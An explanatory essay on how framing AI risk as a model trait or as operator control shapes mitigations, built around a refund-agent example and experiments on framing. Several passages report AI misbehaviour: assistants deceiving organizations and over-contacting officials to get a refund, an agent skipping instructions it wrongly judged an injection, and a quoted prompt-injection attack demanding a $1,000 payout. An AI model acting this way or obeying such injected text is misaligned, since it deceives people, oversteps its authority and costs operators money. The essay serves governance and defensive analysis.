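# How the vocabulary of AI risk shapes which mitigations organizations build

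## Two ways to describe the same AI risk

A mitigation is anything people do to make a harm less likely or less severe. In artificial intelligence (AI), examples include retraining a system to refuse certain requests and having a manager approve every payment it proposes. Money, law and technical access affect which mitigations an organization builds, and the way people describe the risk may too. A description, or *frame*, stresses some features of a problem over others, which points people toward a cause and a remedy.

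People often describe an AI risk in one of two ways. Some describe it as a *model property*, a trait of the trained model itself, such as a tendency to deceive or the ability to break into computers. Others describe it as a matter of *operator control*, the measures that the people running the model use to restrict and oversee it, such as limited permissions, isolation from other systems, monitoring, human approval, and a way to shut it off. The same incident can fit both descriptions.

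### An agent that issues refunds

Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent refund customers. An agent is a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text) connected to software tools that let it act. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a manual for companies new to the technology, lists refund approval among the jobs that suit agents, because it requires judgment about exceptions. The guide also illustrates the danger with a diagram in which a customer tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and send $1,000 to the customer's account. Security engineers call this trick prompt injection.

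Suppose the trick works, and the shop's engineers have to write up what went wrong. One of them writes, "Customers can talk the model into bad refunds." Readers of that sentence will probably think about changing the model. The shop could ask for further training on conversations with manipulative customers, switch to a more capable model, or test each candidate on hostile conversations before choosing one. In one such test, from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a customer demands a refund far above the small goodwill credit that the agent may offer. The agent fails if it promises the money or claims to have passed the request to the finance department. A good score is evidence that the model behaves honestly under pressure, but it doesn't measure how much money the shop would lose if the model failed anyway.

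A colleague looking at the same logs writes, "The agent can pay out without a limit or approval." The natural fixes are now in the payment system and don't require improving the model's judgment. The shop could cap each refund and the daily total, block any payment that doesn't match an order, send large refunds to a member of staff for approval, and add a switch that cuts the agent off from the payment tool.

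Both sentences are true, and a careful organization would act on both. OpenAI recommends a more capable model for hard decisions such as refund approval. It also tells builders to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on factors such as whether the action is reversible and how much money is at stake, and to have a person approve large refunds. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, has separate entries for "agent goal hijack" and "tool misuse" in its list for agents, according to Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*. The $1,000 refund could go under either.

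Some of the risk does lie in the model. Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026) tested six assistants by asking each to recover £350 on a user's behalf for a train ticket after the claim window had closed. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages, 69 of them to government officials, council members and the press. Fable 5.1 told five organizations about the illness of the user's mother and falsely gave it as the reason for the late claim. Because all six assistants had the same task and the same access to the web and email, differences like these are hard to attribute to the conditions they worked under.

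Safeguards around a model also reduce risk but don't eliminate it. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), customer-service agents with no defense took unauthorized actions in 17.3% of hostile conversations. Adding one guard lowered the rate to 8.4%, and adding a different one instead lowered it to 6.6%.

Where a limit is enforced also matters. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a support agent with authority to refund up to $500. The agent correctly passed an $899 request to a billing administrator, but in the same reply it said it had skipped part of its written instructions, a script for talking customers out of a refund, because the wording resembled a prompt injection. An agent could skip a refund limit for the same reason if the limit exists only in its written instructions. If the payment software enforces the limit, the agent cannot exceed it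 by ignoring those instructions.

### Who trains the model and who runs it

The *developer* is the organization that trains a model, and the *deployer* is the one that puts it to use. The *operator* is whoever runs the model in a given setting. In the refund example, an AI laboratory is the developer, and the shop is both deployer and operator.

The two organizations can change different things. A shop that rents access to a model over the internet cannot alter its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, but it can choose another supplier, rewrite the instructions and set payment limits. The developer can retrain the model but has never seen the shop's order records and does not know what the shop counts as a bad refund. The shop is the one likely to face the angry customer. The payments news site PYMNTS reports in *Courts to Companies* (2026) that courts have been holding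 companies to what their chatbots tell people.

AI developers also operate their own models. Before a laboratory sells a model, its staff test it on the laboratory's computers and often use it for their own work, so the laboratory decides what the model can access and who monitors it. OpenAI ran one model internally on long tasks, and the model took actions that its users did not want. The company then built a monitor that reviews the whole run of actions, can pause the session, and alerts the user. When engineers replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI had both trained the model and set the conditions in which it misbehaved, so either description of the risk would have fit.

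Calling something a model property also leaves open who is responsible for it. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) traces a model's judgment back to the people who produced its training data, ranked its answers, wrote its guiding principles and set its testing thresholds. When commentators say a model "went rogue", Singhal argues, they report a gap in human judgment as an act of the machine. The argument relies on the engineering tradition of *system safety*, which treats safety as a property of a whole system of parts, people and procedures. Singhal would include the training process in that system, so a shop that blamed only its missing payment limit would also be leaving people out.

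### Is safety a property of the model?

In their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected the model-property description almost entirely. They argued that whether an output does harm often depends on information the model doesn't have. In phishing, for example, a criminal sends an email that lures the reader to a malicious web page. The email may be an ordinary note about a deadline with a link in it, and the criminal has no reason to show the model the page behind the link. A developer could therefore guarantee that a model never wrote a phishing email only by stopping it from writing emails.

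Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern elsewhere. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about synthetic biology in general, and a propagandist can have a model summarize true news stories and then add misleading context by hand. They conclude that defenses against misuse belong mainly outside the model, at the points where attackers use its output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

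The essay is mostly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. Some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and they want the model to refuse to produce it. They also think there is some use in *alignment*, the effort to make a model's own aims and conduct match what people intend.

The refund agent is a harder case for them than the phishing email. A phisher hides the context from the model, whereas the shop wants the model to have it and can supply much of it by connecting the order history, the delivery record and the refund policy. Some context would still be missing, since a customer who lies about receiving an empty box writes the same message as one who really did.

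But supplying the context may not be enough. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) tested 12 models on situations in which a new fact made a normally safe action harmful. The models often stuck with the action anyway, and in many of these failures they had correctly predicted the consequences. This brittleness was 17.4 percentage points greater on safety tasks than on tasks of everyday common sense. When a model has the relevant fact and foresees the harm but goes ahead, the fault lies in the model, and Narayanan and Kapoor's point about missing information does not cover it.

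Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, replied to the essay in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. O'Keefe (2024) granted that the essay made important points but objected to its blanket claim. O'Keefe argues that safety is sometimes a model property in the sense that it sometimes makes sense to intervene at the model. At other times it is better to intervene in the surrounding system or the setting of use, and finding the right place takes skill. This changes the question from where safety resides to where a measure works best. The two sides are closer on that practical question than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor's exceptions are themselves cases in which the model is the best place to act.

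*A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, a policy essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes the same dispute as a choice about where to intervene. Supporters of work on the model say that measures at training and release can reduce the risk from later uses, which matters more as those uses multiply. Critics reply that constraining models holds back useful applications and does little to prevent harm. The essay leans toward the critics, but it cites research suggesting that measures applied to the training data may be highly effective against certain harms from models whose weights anyone can download. Measures around such models are easy to remove.

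*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tried to measure how much the model and its deployment each contribute to risk in medicine. It tested models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under several conditions, such as with or without supporting evidence to read. The conditions explained more of the variation in dangerous errors than the model family did, and the paper proposed treating clinical safety as a "deployment property". However, the cleanest evidence in the study was written by people who knew the right answers, so no hospital could reproduce that condition. The finding that conditions mattered more than model family also depends on which models and conditions were compared, and it would be a stretch to apply it to refunds.

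### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, use *downstream* safety for the traditional safety engineering practice of assessing a system in its setting of use, and *upstream* safety for work on general-purpose models before anyone has chosen a setting. In their example, a humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit its force and take great care over the control software. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important measure may be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work.

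Most testing of AI models is upstream in this sense. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) points out that evaluators largely look at isolated prompts and responses, without the interface or users of a real product. The results can be hard to interpret. McDermid and colleagues note that attempts to break a model's safeguards succeed at rates in the tens of percent, while engineers of physical systems may aim for one unsafe failure in a million hours of operation. Whether the AI failure rate is alarming depends on how the model is used. A shop might tolerate a model that gives in to one hostile customer in ten if it can refund at most $20, but the same model would be a disaster with access to the shop's whole account.

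This division is similar to the one between model properties and operator controls, but not identical. Downstream assessors know the setting and upstream assessors don't, though knowledge can pass between them. McDermid and colleagues suggest that upstream testing could produce a catalogue of the ways a model departs from what people intend, and that downstream engineers could then work out what each departure would do in their own setting. For example, a developer might report that a model gives in to repeated pleading, and the shop would work out the cost.

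Several common measures fit neither division cleanly. One is a filter that the developer ships with a model to block dangerous requests. The filter does not change the weights, so it is not a trait of the trained model, but the shop may have no way to adjust it and will experience it as part of the product. McDermid and colleagues count such filters as upstream. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) sorts measures into control of the training data, changes to what the model has learned, and guardrails around the finished system, and the filter would fall among the guardrails. If the developer hosts the model and runs the filter itself, the filter also meets the definition of an operator control, with the developer as operator. The opposite problem arises when a deployer trains the model further, because the organization running the model is then changing its traits. Anyone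 who counts "model measures" and "operator measures" needs to say where they put cases like these, because the totals depend partly on that choice.

### From the description to the measure

Companies spend heavily on *red teaming* (having people attack a model to find its faults), and policymakers look for an amount of training computation above which to regulate. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that both do so because they assume safety is a model property. If they are right, a way of describing risk has already influenced a great deal of spending and lawmaking. But their essay doesn't test this causal claim, and it ends by suggesting that the assumption has lasted because it is convenient. If safety were a model property, companies could settle whether a model was safe to release, researchers could apply the technical methods they already have, and everyone would know who was liable. On that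 account, people choose the description of risk that suits their existing interests.

Given the same logs and the same loss from a refund agent, would engineers who read "customers can talk the model into bad refunds" build something different from engineers who read "the agent can pay out without a limit or approval"? Observing real organizations cannot easily answer this. A company that rents its model will add a payment limit whatever its staff call the problem, because it cannot retrain the model, and a developer with a large training team may retrain for practical reasons too. A fair test has to keep the facts, budget and technical access the same and change only the words.

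## How a description could change what an organization builds

A description might change what engineers build by changing what people think caused a loss, which department deals with it, what a contract or law requires, or who takes the blame. But an organization could also choose its measures first, for reasons such as cost, and find the words afterwards, in which case the words would not have caused the choice.

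### Picking out a cause

The best-known account of the first connection comes from communication research, where Entman's *Framing* (1993) listed four things a frame can do: define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass moral judgment and suggest a remedy. Entman's example is American news coverage during the Cold War, which treated a foreign civil war as a problem, named communist rebels as its source, condemned them for atheistic aggression, and recommended American support for the other side.

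A frame doesn't have to do all four things. "Customers can talk the model into bad refunds" defines a problem, locates the cause in the model and hints at a remedy, but it doesn't condemn anyone.

Entman treats what a frame leaves out as just as important as what it includes. In the debate before the 1991 Gulf War, American news coverage offered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, either war now or sanctions now with war likely later. Political elites tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between the two countries, so the coverage barely mentioned it. Engineers could similarly argue about whether to switch models or rewrite the agent's instructions, and never discuss a payment limit.

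Donald Schön, who taught at MIT, made a related argument about social policy in a 1979 paper that UIA's *Generative metaphor and policy-making* quotes at length. He thought the difficulty came more from how people define problems than from how they solve them. Someone who sees a slum as "blight", a kind of disease, will look for something to remove, while someone who sees it as a natural community will look for ways to improve life there. He thought such metaphors influence people most when nobody notices them, and that spelling one out lets people ask whether it fits. He also believed that facts cannot settle a conflict between frames, because each side has already selected its facts. That seems too pessimistic in the case of the refund agent, since the engineers all have the same logs and can calculate how much money each fix would have saved.

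Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not show that the frame influenced anyone. Readers have their own ideas and may not notice an emphasis that doesn't match those ideas. An experienced payments engineer will probably think of a refund limit after reading either sentence.

### Deciding which department takes over

A description also puts a problem into a category, and organizations often assign staff, budgets and standards by category. If the shop logs its refund loss as fraud, the case goes to people who look for dishonest customers, but if it logs the loss as a software defect, the case goes to engineers. A clerk choosing from a drop-down menu could determine which group gets the case, without anyone changing their mind about the cause.

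Whether an organization describes a risk as a matter of "safety" or "security" can change what it builds. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains that safety engineers try to stop a system from harming its surroundings, while security engineers try to protect the system from hostile surroundings. Safety work therefore relies on hazard analysis, which lists the conditions under which the system could do harm and estimates how likely and severe each harm would be. Security work relies on threat modelling, which identifies who might attack the system and what they could steal, alter or disable.

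A threat model of the refund agent would include the manipulative customer. It might miss the case where a confusing order history leads the agent to refund an honest customer twice, because that case involves no attacker. A hazard analysis should catch both. Khlaaf argues that where harm is the main concern, a safety assessment can often include the threat model.

The standard that comes with a category may also leave out part of how a system works in use. Elish (2019) points out in *Moral Crumple Zones* that regulators certify an aircraft autopilot as software, although in flight it works as a combination of software, hardware and pilots. Under the certification standard, the autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who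 stalled the aircraft. All 228 people on board died. The autopilot had not malfunctioned under its certification standard, and no certificate covered the interaction between the automation and the crew.

An organization can also adopt a new category and new work at the same time without one causing the other. Singhal notes that in 2025 the United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and refocused it on national security and crime. The government may have decided on the new work first and chosen a name to suit it.

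### Turning a term into a duty

Once a term is in a contract or a law, it can affect people who don't find it convincing. A US aviation regulation makes the "pilot in command" directly responsible for operating the aircraft. Elish reports that the rule hasn't changed for decades and that courts have consistently used it to decide who is liable, even though automation now shares control of the flight. The drafters may have had good reasons for the wording, but they wrote it for different conditions.

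A contract for the refund agent could work the same way. A clause stating that "the agent shall not issue unauthorized refunds" would give the supplier a reason to test and retrain the model, while one stating that "the shop shall set a maximum refund" would require the shop to configure its payment system. Either clause would remain binding after the people who negotiated it had left.

Describing a risk as something the model does can still lead an organization to build an operator control, such as monitoring. California requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", a term that, as Singhal notes, covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A developer cannot report deception that it hasn't noticed, so the reporting duty gives it a reason to monitor the model.

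### Moving the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish calls a person a *moral crumple zone* when they had limited control over an automated system but take the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control-room staff had no direct reading of the water in one important tank and had to infer it from another, which stayed full throughout. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error.

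In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Coverage soon turned to the safety driver, whom video showed glancing down. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognize the pedestrian and that the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. The two explanations suggest different measures. Someone who blames the driver will want better supervision of drivers, while someone who has read the report may ask why the braking was off.

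Elish studies how the public assigns blame, and does not trace what engineers changed afterwards. An investigation can blame staff for an accident and still recommend changing the conditions they worked in, as the presidential commission on Three Mile Island did. The commission wrote that the equipment was good enough that, without human failures, the accident would have been minor. Yet one of its central recommendations was more attention to human factors engineering, which fits equipment to the people who use it.

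The person nearest to an accident does not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. When people have good evidence early, a convenient description may be less likely to mislead them.

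### The conscience fallacy

Singhal argues that AI governance has reversed Elish's pattern. The model now takes the blame, in explanations if not in law, and the people and institutions behind it are protected. Several laws and developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which developers commit to safeguards for increasingly capable models, list risks such as a model evading control or undermining its safeguards. Singhal reads these texts as blaming the model alone for its failures. When failures are attributed to the model, people respond with a new safeguard, a tighter threshold or a revised set of principles for the model, and nobody examines the human decisions that produced its behavior.

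This leads to a distinction between safety and security that differs a little from Khlaaf's. The international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, where society's values determine what is tolerable. In computing, security commonly means enforcing a policy written by the system's owner. Singhal thinks the frameworks look much more like security, because the developer sets the thresholds and then checks whether the model stays within them. Locking a gun in a safe makes the gun secure, but whether people get shot also depends on the laws, training and norms that govern gun owners. Similarly, a developer could follow its framework exactly while the system made up of the model, its users and the surrounding software remained unsafe.

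Singhal calls the mistake the *conscience fallacy*, the belief that a system is safe because its most visible component has a conscience. Even a refund model with excellent judgment has only the information it receives, so it cannot detect whether the payment software will send the same refund twice.

But Singhal also concedes that some laws extend responsibility beyond the model. The European Union's AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk systems to follow the instructions and to put competent people in charge of oversight. It also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to consider risks arising from use. Singhal calls this the right instinct and objects only that responsibility doesn't extend to the people whose data and judgments shaped the model. If so, "sole author" is too strong to describe AI law in general. A statute can define one risk by a model's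 capabilities and elsewhere give duties to the people running a system. The phrase fits better when Singhal applies it to particular definitions of failure, such as the one in California's law.

The frameworks also include monitoring and restricted access to tools. A developer worried that a model will evade control has an obvious reason to limit what it can reach, so describing the risk as coming from the model can lead to safeguards outside the model. Singhal replies that developers still choose the risk categories and judge whether their own measures are sufficient. That is a serious complaint, but describing the risk differently would not settle who decides how much risk is acceptable. Singhal presents the argument as one about definitions and leaves open how well the measures work.

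### Borrowed terms and false assurance

A word can also stop people from building something by making them think the work is already done. Khlaaf's example is "red teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organization can detect and respond to it. In AI, the term has come to mean probing a language model for harmful outputs and later updating the model. A shop's security manager who reads that a supplier "red-teamed" its refund agent might assume the exercise covered detection and response, and so never check whether the shop's own staff would notice an attack.

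Khlaaf similarly objects to treating alignment as safety. In engineering terms, alignment is a system requirement, a statement of what the system should do to satisfy the people it serves. Safety is about the harm a system could do even while meeting its requirements. A self-driving car might be required to move into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement would forbid it from crossing the lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner too sharply. A car could meet the first requirement and violate the second, and a team that took "aligned" to mean "safe" might never write the second.

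Khlaaf thinks AI red teaming explores safety under a name taken from security, while Singhal thinks the frameworks provide security but are labelled as safety. Both can be right because they are describing different activities. Either kind of mislabelling could lead a reader to credit an organization with work that nobody did. Learning how often this leads anyone to drop a useful measure would require evidence about behavior, which an analysis of the terms cannot provide.

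### Solutions looking for problems

On the rival account, organizations choose measures based on cost, liability and feasibility, then find words to match. The shop sets a payment limit because that is the cheapest fix. Its lawyers might then prefer "a customer manipulated the model" to "we set no limit", because the second sounds like an admission. A company selling approval software will call the incident a failure of approval. The words would then match the measures well, even if they had no effect on which measures were chosen.

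This account has a long history in the study of organizations. In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) drew on studies of universities to describe organizations as containing "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". The political scientist John Kingdon applied the idea to the US federal government in a 1984 book. In his model, problems, proposed policies and politics develop largely separately, and change becomes possible when someone joins them during a brief window of opportunity. In a passage reproduced by the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, Kingdon writes that people develop solutions to serve their own interests, such as keeping a job or expanding their unit, and not in response to a problem.

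Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, explains why a solution has to be ready before a crisis draws attention to the problem. Policymakers' attention moves on quickly, while workable proposals for major change can take years or decades to develop.

Suppose the shop's security team asked for approval software two years ago and got no money. The morning after the refund loss, the team describes the incident as "a payment without approval", and the finance director signs the order. The team had chosen the product long before the incident, even though the description came before the purchase and seems to explain it. Entman's account also allows for this, since he calls the frame in a news text an "imprint of power", a trace of the interests that competed to dominate the text. Narayanan and Kapoor make a version of the same argument when they suspect that people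 treat safety as a model property because it is convenient.

Kingdon's model is very popular, but that doesn't mean it is well confirmed. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 334 journal articles applying it between 2014 and 2022, but they also report criticism that researchers often fail to define and measure its concepts consistently. The model is also a theory of government agendas, so it may not fit an engineering team that can write its own fix in a day rather than wait for one to mature.

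Wording could matter even if the rival account is right. Cairney treats problem definition as necessary but not sufficient for major policy change. Campaigners for tobacco control had scientific evidence that smoking was harmful, but they also emphasized harm to children, set a right to clean air against the right to smoke, and called smoking an "epidemic". Perhaps cost and feasibility determine which measures are available, and the description of the risk helps people choose among them. If so, wording should matter most to an organization that could build either kind of measure, such as a developer that both trains and runs a model, and least to an organization with only one practical option.

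### Four tests for the evidence

If a company bought approval software in March and first spoke of "missing oversight" in June, the phrase did not cause the purchase. If the phrase came first, that is only weak evidence that it caused the purchase, because the staff who wrote the description may already have had a product in mind. Budget requests from before the description was written would help to show whether they did.

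The facts also have to stay the same when the words change. Entman describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the experimenters said that one program would save 200 people, 72% chose it. When they said that 400 people would die under the same program, 22% chose it. If each engineer read only one of the two sentences about the refund agent, the engineers would have different information as well as different wording. Some would learn that customers are manipulating the agent, and others that there is no limit. Giving everyone the full logs would fix that.

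A third test is whether anyone acted differently. Relabelling something without changing the measures behind it can look like reform from outside. An engineer can say in a survey that human approval is important without having built an approval step. Money spent, permissions removed and software put into use are better evidence than survey answers or new names. For the renamed British institute, this test would mean comparing its work before and after 2025.

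Finally, a change in vocabulary may coincide with other changes. The tobacco campaigners used new frames and scientific evidence together, so their success cannot show how much the frames contributed. Organizations may adopt new terms after an accident, a new law or a change of leadership, any of which could alter what they build even if the vocabulary had no effect. Comparing organizations that had the same kind of accident under the same law but described it differently would be more informative.

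## Experiments on wording and remedies outside AI

Researchers have tested whether a description changes people's choice of remedy by giving different people the same facts in different words. The experiments have covered crime, traffic deaths, industrial accidents and software design. Many participants were students or members of the public with no part in any real decision, but a few experiments used people closer to such decisions, like construction staff.

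### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments are by Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*. They began by asking 28 people what a city should do about a literal wild beast or virus. Everyone who imagined the beast wanted to capture it and then kill or cage it, while everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop it from spreading. If people carry these remedies over to crime, readers who see crime described as a beast should want more police and prisons, and those who see it described as a virus should want to deal with causes such as poverty.

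In the first full experiment, 485 students read a paragraph about crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighborhood, and the other half read that it was "a virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighborhood. Both versions gave the same statistics, including a rise from 330 murders in 2004 to over 500 in 2007. The students then wrote what Addison should do, and two coders who didn't know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement and social reform. Among the students who read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus.

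In a second experiment, with 253 people online, the researchers changed only one word, calling crime either "a beast" or "a virus" ravaging the city. The result was similar, at 71% for "beast" and 54% for "virus". Many people had asked only for more police, which could mean more arrests or more prevention. The researchers had also asked what police officers in Addison were for. When they used those replies to reclassify the unclear answers, the gap widened to 59% against 37%.

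Although the metaphor influenced people, only 3% of the students and 7% of the online group picked it when asked which part of the text had influenced them most. Most pointed to the statistics. Asking engineers whether the wording of an incident report swayed them would therefore probably reveal little.

Two more experiments tested how the effect works. In one, people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a version of the text without either word. About 64% of each group proposed enforcement, so having the word in mind was not enough to produce the effect. In the other, people chose one of four topics to investigate further. When the metaphor was in the first sentence, 40% of the "beast" readers chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22% of the "virus" readers. A final experiment moved the metaphor to the last sentence, and the difference disappeared. Thibodeau and Boroditsky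 concluded that people use an early metaphor to interpret what they read next. If they are right, the title of an incident report should influence readers more than its closing line.

### A failed replication and a disputed reply

*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) replaced the open question with a list of five measures: street patrols, longer prison sentences, better schooling, welfare and jobs, and neighborhood watch programs. It again found that the beast metaphor led more people to choose enforcement. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) reported four follow-up experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, and none showed an effect of the metaphor.

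Steen and colleagues added a neutral version, "Crime is a problem". They also wrote versions without the other phrases that could support either metaphor, such as a remark that the city's "defense systems have weakened". Each person ranked the five measures, and their score was the number of enforcement measures in their top two. In the largest experiment, with 1,026 people, the average score was 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem".

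The first three experiments had about 250 people each and would probably have missed a small effect. The researchers ran the fourth because they calculated that they needed at least 967 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

In two of the experiments, people ranked the measures both before and after reading. Support for enforcement rose whichever version they read, and the metaphor made no visible difference to the rise. In the American experiment, the average went from 0.75 to 1.15. Steen and colleagues suggest that simply reading about crime made people favor enforcement. People may instead have answered differently because the problem had changed, since the first ranking was for the country's top ten cities and the second was for a town where crime was rising fast.

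In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that the scoring was out of date. Both teams had counted neighborhood watch programs as enforcement. In 2011, people gave these programs an average rating of 59 on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), but a new group in 2014 rated them at 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore reclassified the programs as reform and pooled some of the data from Steen's largest experiment with data from 526 new participants. With the new scoring, 34.0% of "beast" readers and 29.6% of "virus" readers made enforcement their first choice. With the old scoring, the virus metaphor seemed to make people favor enforcement more than the beast metaphor did.

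A result that reverses when researchers reclassify one answer is fragile, and Thibodeau and Boroditsky published the new classification only after another team had reported no effect. The ratings support the new classification, although the 2011 ratings came from only 35 people. Their new experiment, which left out the disputed answer, is a better test. It offered 521 people a choice between street patrols and school reform, and 61.0% of "beast" readers chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of "virus" readers. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time.

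The 2011 paper described the metaphor's effect as larger than the difference between Democrats and Republicans. In the new experiment, the metaphor shifted answers by about 8 percentage points, while the two parties differed by 22 points.

At least one replication of the 2011 study has succeeded. FORRT's *Metaphors We Think With*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a German-language version from 2016 that reproduced the main result. The effect is probably real, but it seems smaller than the first experiments suggested and seems to depend on how researchers ask the question.

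### The average effect of a metaphor

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 91 experiments with 34,783 participants. Each experiment compared a metaphorical description of a political topic with a non-metaphorical one. The average effect was a Cohen's *d* of 0.11, where *d* is the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the typical spread of individual answers. With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen reader of the metaphor will be more persuaded than a randomly chosen reader of the other version about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. An earlier review, *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor a Meta-Analysis*, found a similarly small effect on attitudes, a correlation of 0.07.

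Within that average, the effect was only 0.04 when experimenters used metaphorical words, such as "battle" or "attack" for politics, but 0.22 when they built the text around a metaphorical idea. Election coverage about each side's strategy for winning, for example, is built around the idea of politics as war, even if the reporter never uses a military word.

This suggests that, for an AI incident, a whole report about how the model deceived people would influence readers more than the word "deceptive" in the title. But articles about campaign strategy and articles about policy also contain different information, so some of the larger effect may come from the content rather than the metaphor.

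The estimate may also be a little high. Studies in journals had an average effect of 0.13, while dissertations, conference papers and a book chapter averaged 0.05, which could mean that positive results are more likely to be published in journals. However, the meta-analysis covers only comparisons with a neutral description, so it leaves out the 2011 crime experiments. Two metaphors that push readers in opposite directions could produce a larger gap than either would against neutral wording. The two sentences about the refund agent are also competing descriptions, with neither serving as a neutral baseline.

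### Blame in traffic news

Traffic crashes are closer to the AI case, because a reader can blame a person or the conditions around that person. *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?* (Goddard, Ralph and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on the wording of news articles about crashes that kill pedestrians. Some of the changes were tiny, such as adding "by a car" to "A pedestrian was hit and killed", an example given in Rutgers Bloustein School's *Does news coverage of crashes affect perceived blame?* (2020).

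BikePGH's *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2023), a summary for journalists, reports that shifting the focus of a text about a crash to the driver reduced blame for the victim by 30%. It also reports that connecting the crash to similar crashes increased support for sidewalks, crosswalks and lower speeds. BikePGH campaigns for safer streets, so it has an interest in the result.

Moving the focus from the victim to the driver, which is mainly a change of emphasis, affected blame. Adding context increased support for street improvements. In the advice to journalists, adding context means describing the setting of the crash and including local and national figures. A reader who learns that several people have died on the same road has a new reason to want a crosswalk there. The experiment is useful to editors, who can decide what to put in an article, but the result on street improvements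 doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

Goddard, Ralph and colleagues (2019) also wrote an article for reporters, *Hey Reporters, Stop Blaming Crashes on the Victims*. They warn about mentioning that a pedestrian was outside a crosswalk, and advise reporters to check whether a crosswalk was available and to add that crossing elsewhere is legal in many places. Without that context, readers may conclude that the victim would be alive if they had used the crosswalk. Psychologists call such a thought a *counterfactual* because it imagines a change to something that has already happened.

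### "If only the worker had not"

Morris, Moore and Sim (1999), in *Choosing remedies after accidents*, tested whether counterfactuals affect the remedies people choose. They wanted to know why managers often retrain or replace workers after an accident, even when they could change the equipment instead. They argued that people find it easier to imagine a person acting differently than to imagine a different machine, even if the person is no easier to change in practice.

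They wrote a story about a lawn mower factory that had started building a new model on its old assembly line. The mowers no longer arrived at a steady pace, and some experienced workers had begun reaching up the line to start on a mower before it was secured at their station, though the foreman had cautioned against it. One day a worker called Paul overbalanced while doing this, and a mower fell onto expensive testing equipment. As with the refund agent, saying that Paul reached up the line suggests a different fix from saying that the line delivered mowers unevenly, though both are true.

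In a pilot study, 54 undergraduates compared changing a factory's work environment with changing its workers. The researchers told them the factory could afford either one. On a seven-point scale of effectiveness, the students gave changes to the work environment an average of 5.51 and changes to the workers 3.31. Only 13% rated changing the workers as the better plan.

The researchers then asked 58 management students to act as a manager. Each student first completed a sentence that began "If only" and ended "this accident would not have happened", and then wrote what they would do. Of the 27 students whose sentence was about the worker, 56% decided to retrain the workers. Of the 23 whose sentence was about the assembly line, 13% did. In a version with 93 museum visitors, who chose between ready-made answers, the corresponding figures were 49% and 21%.

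These figures show only a correlation, because the participants chose their own "if only" thoughts. Someone who already believes that careless workers cause most accidents would probably think of Paul first and also want to retrain him, even if thinking of Paul had no influence on the choice of remedy. A participant might also have settled on a remedy first and picked an "if only" to match, which would fit the garbage can model. Or participants may have wanted their two answers to look consistent.

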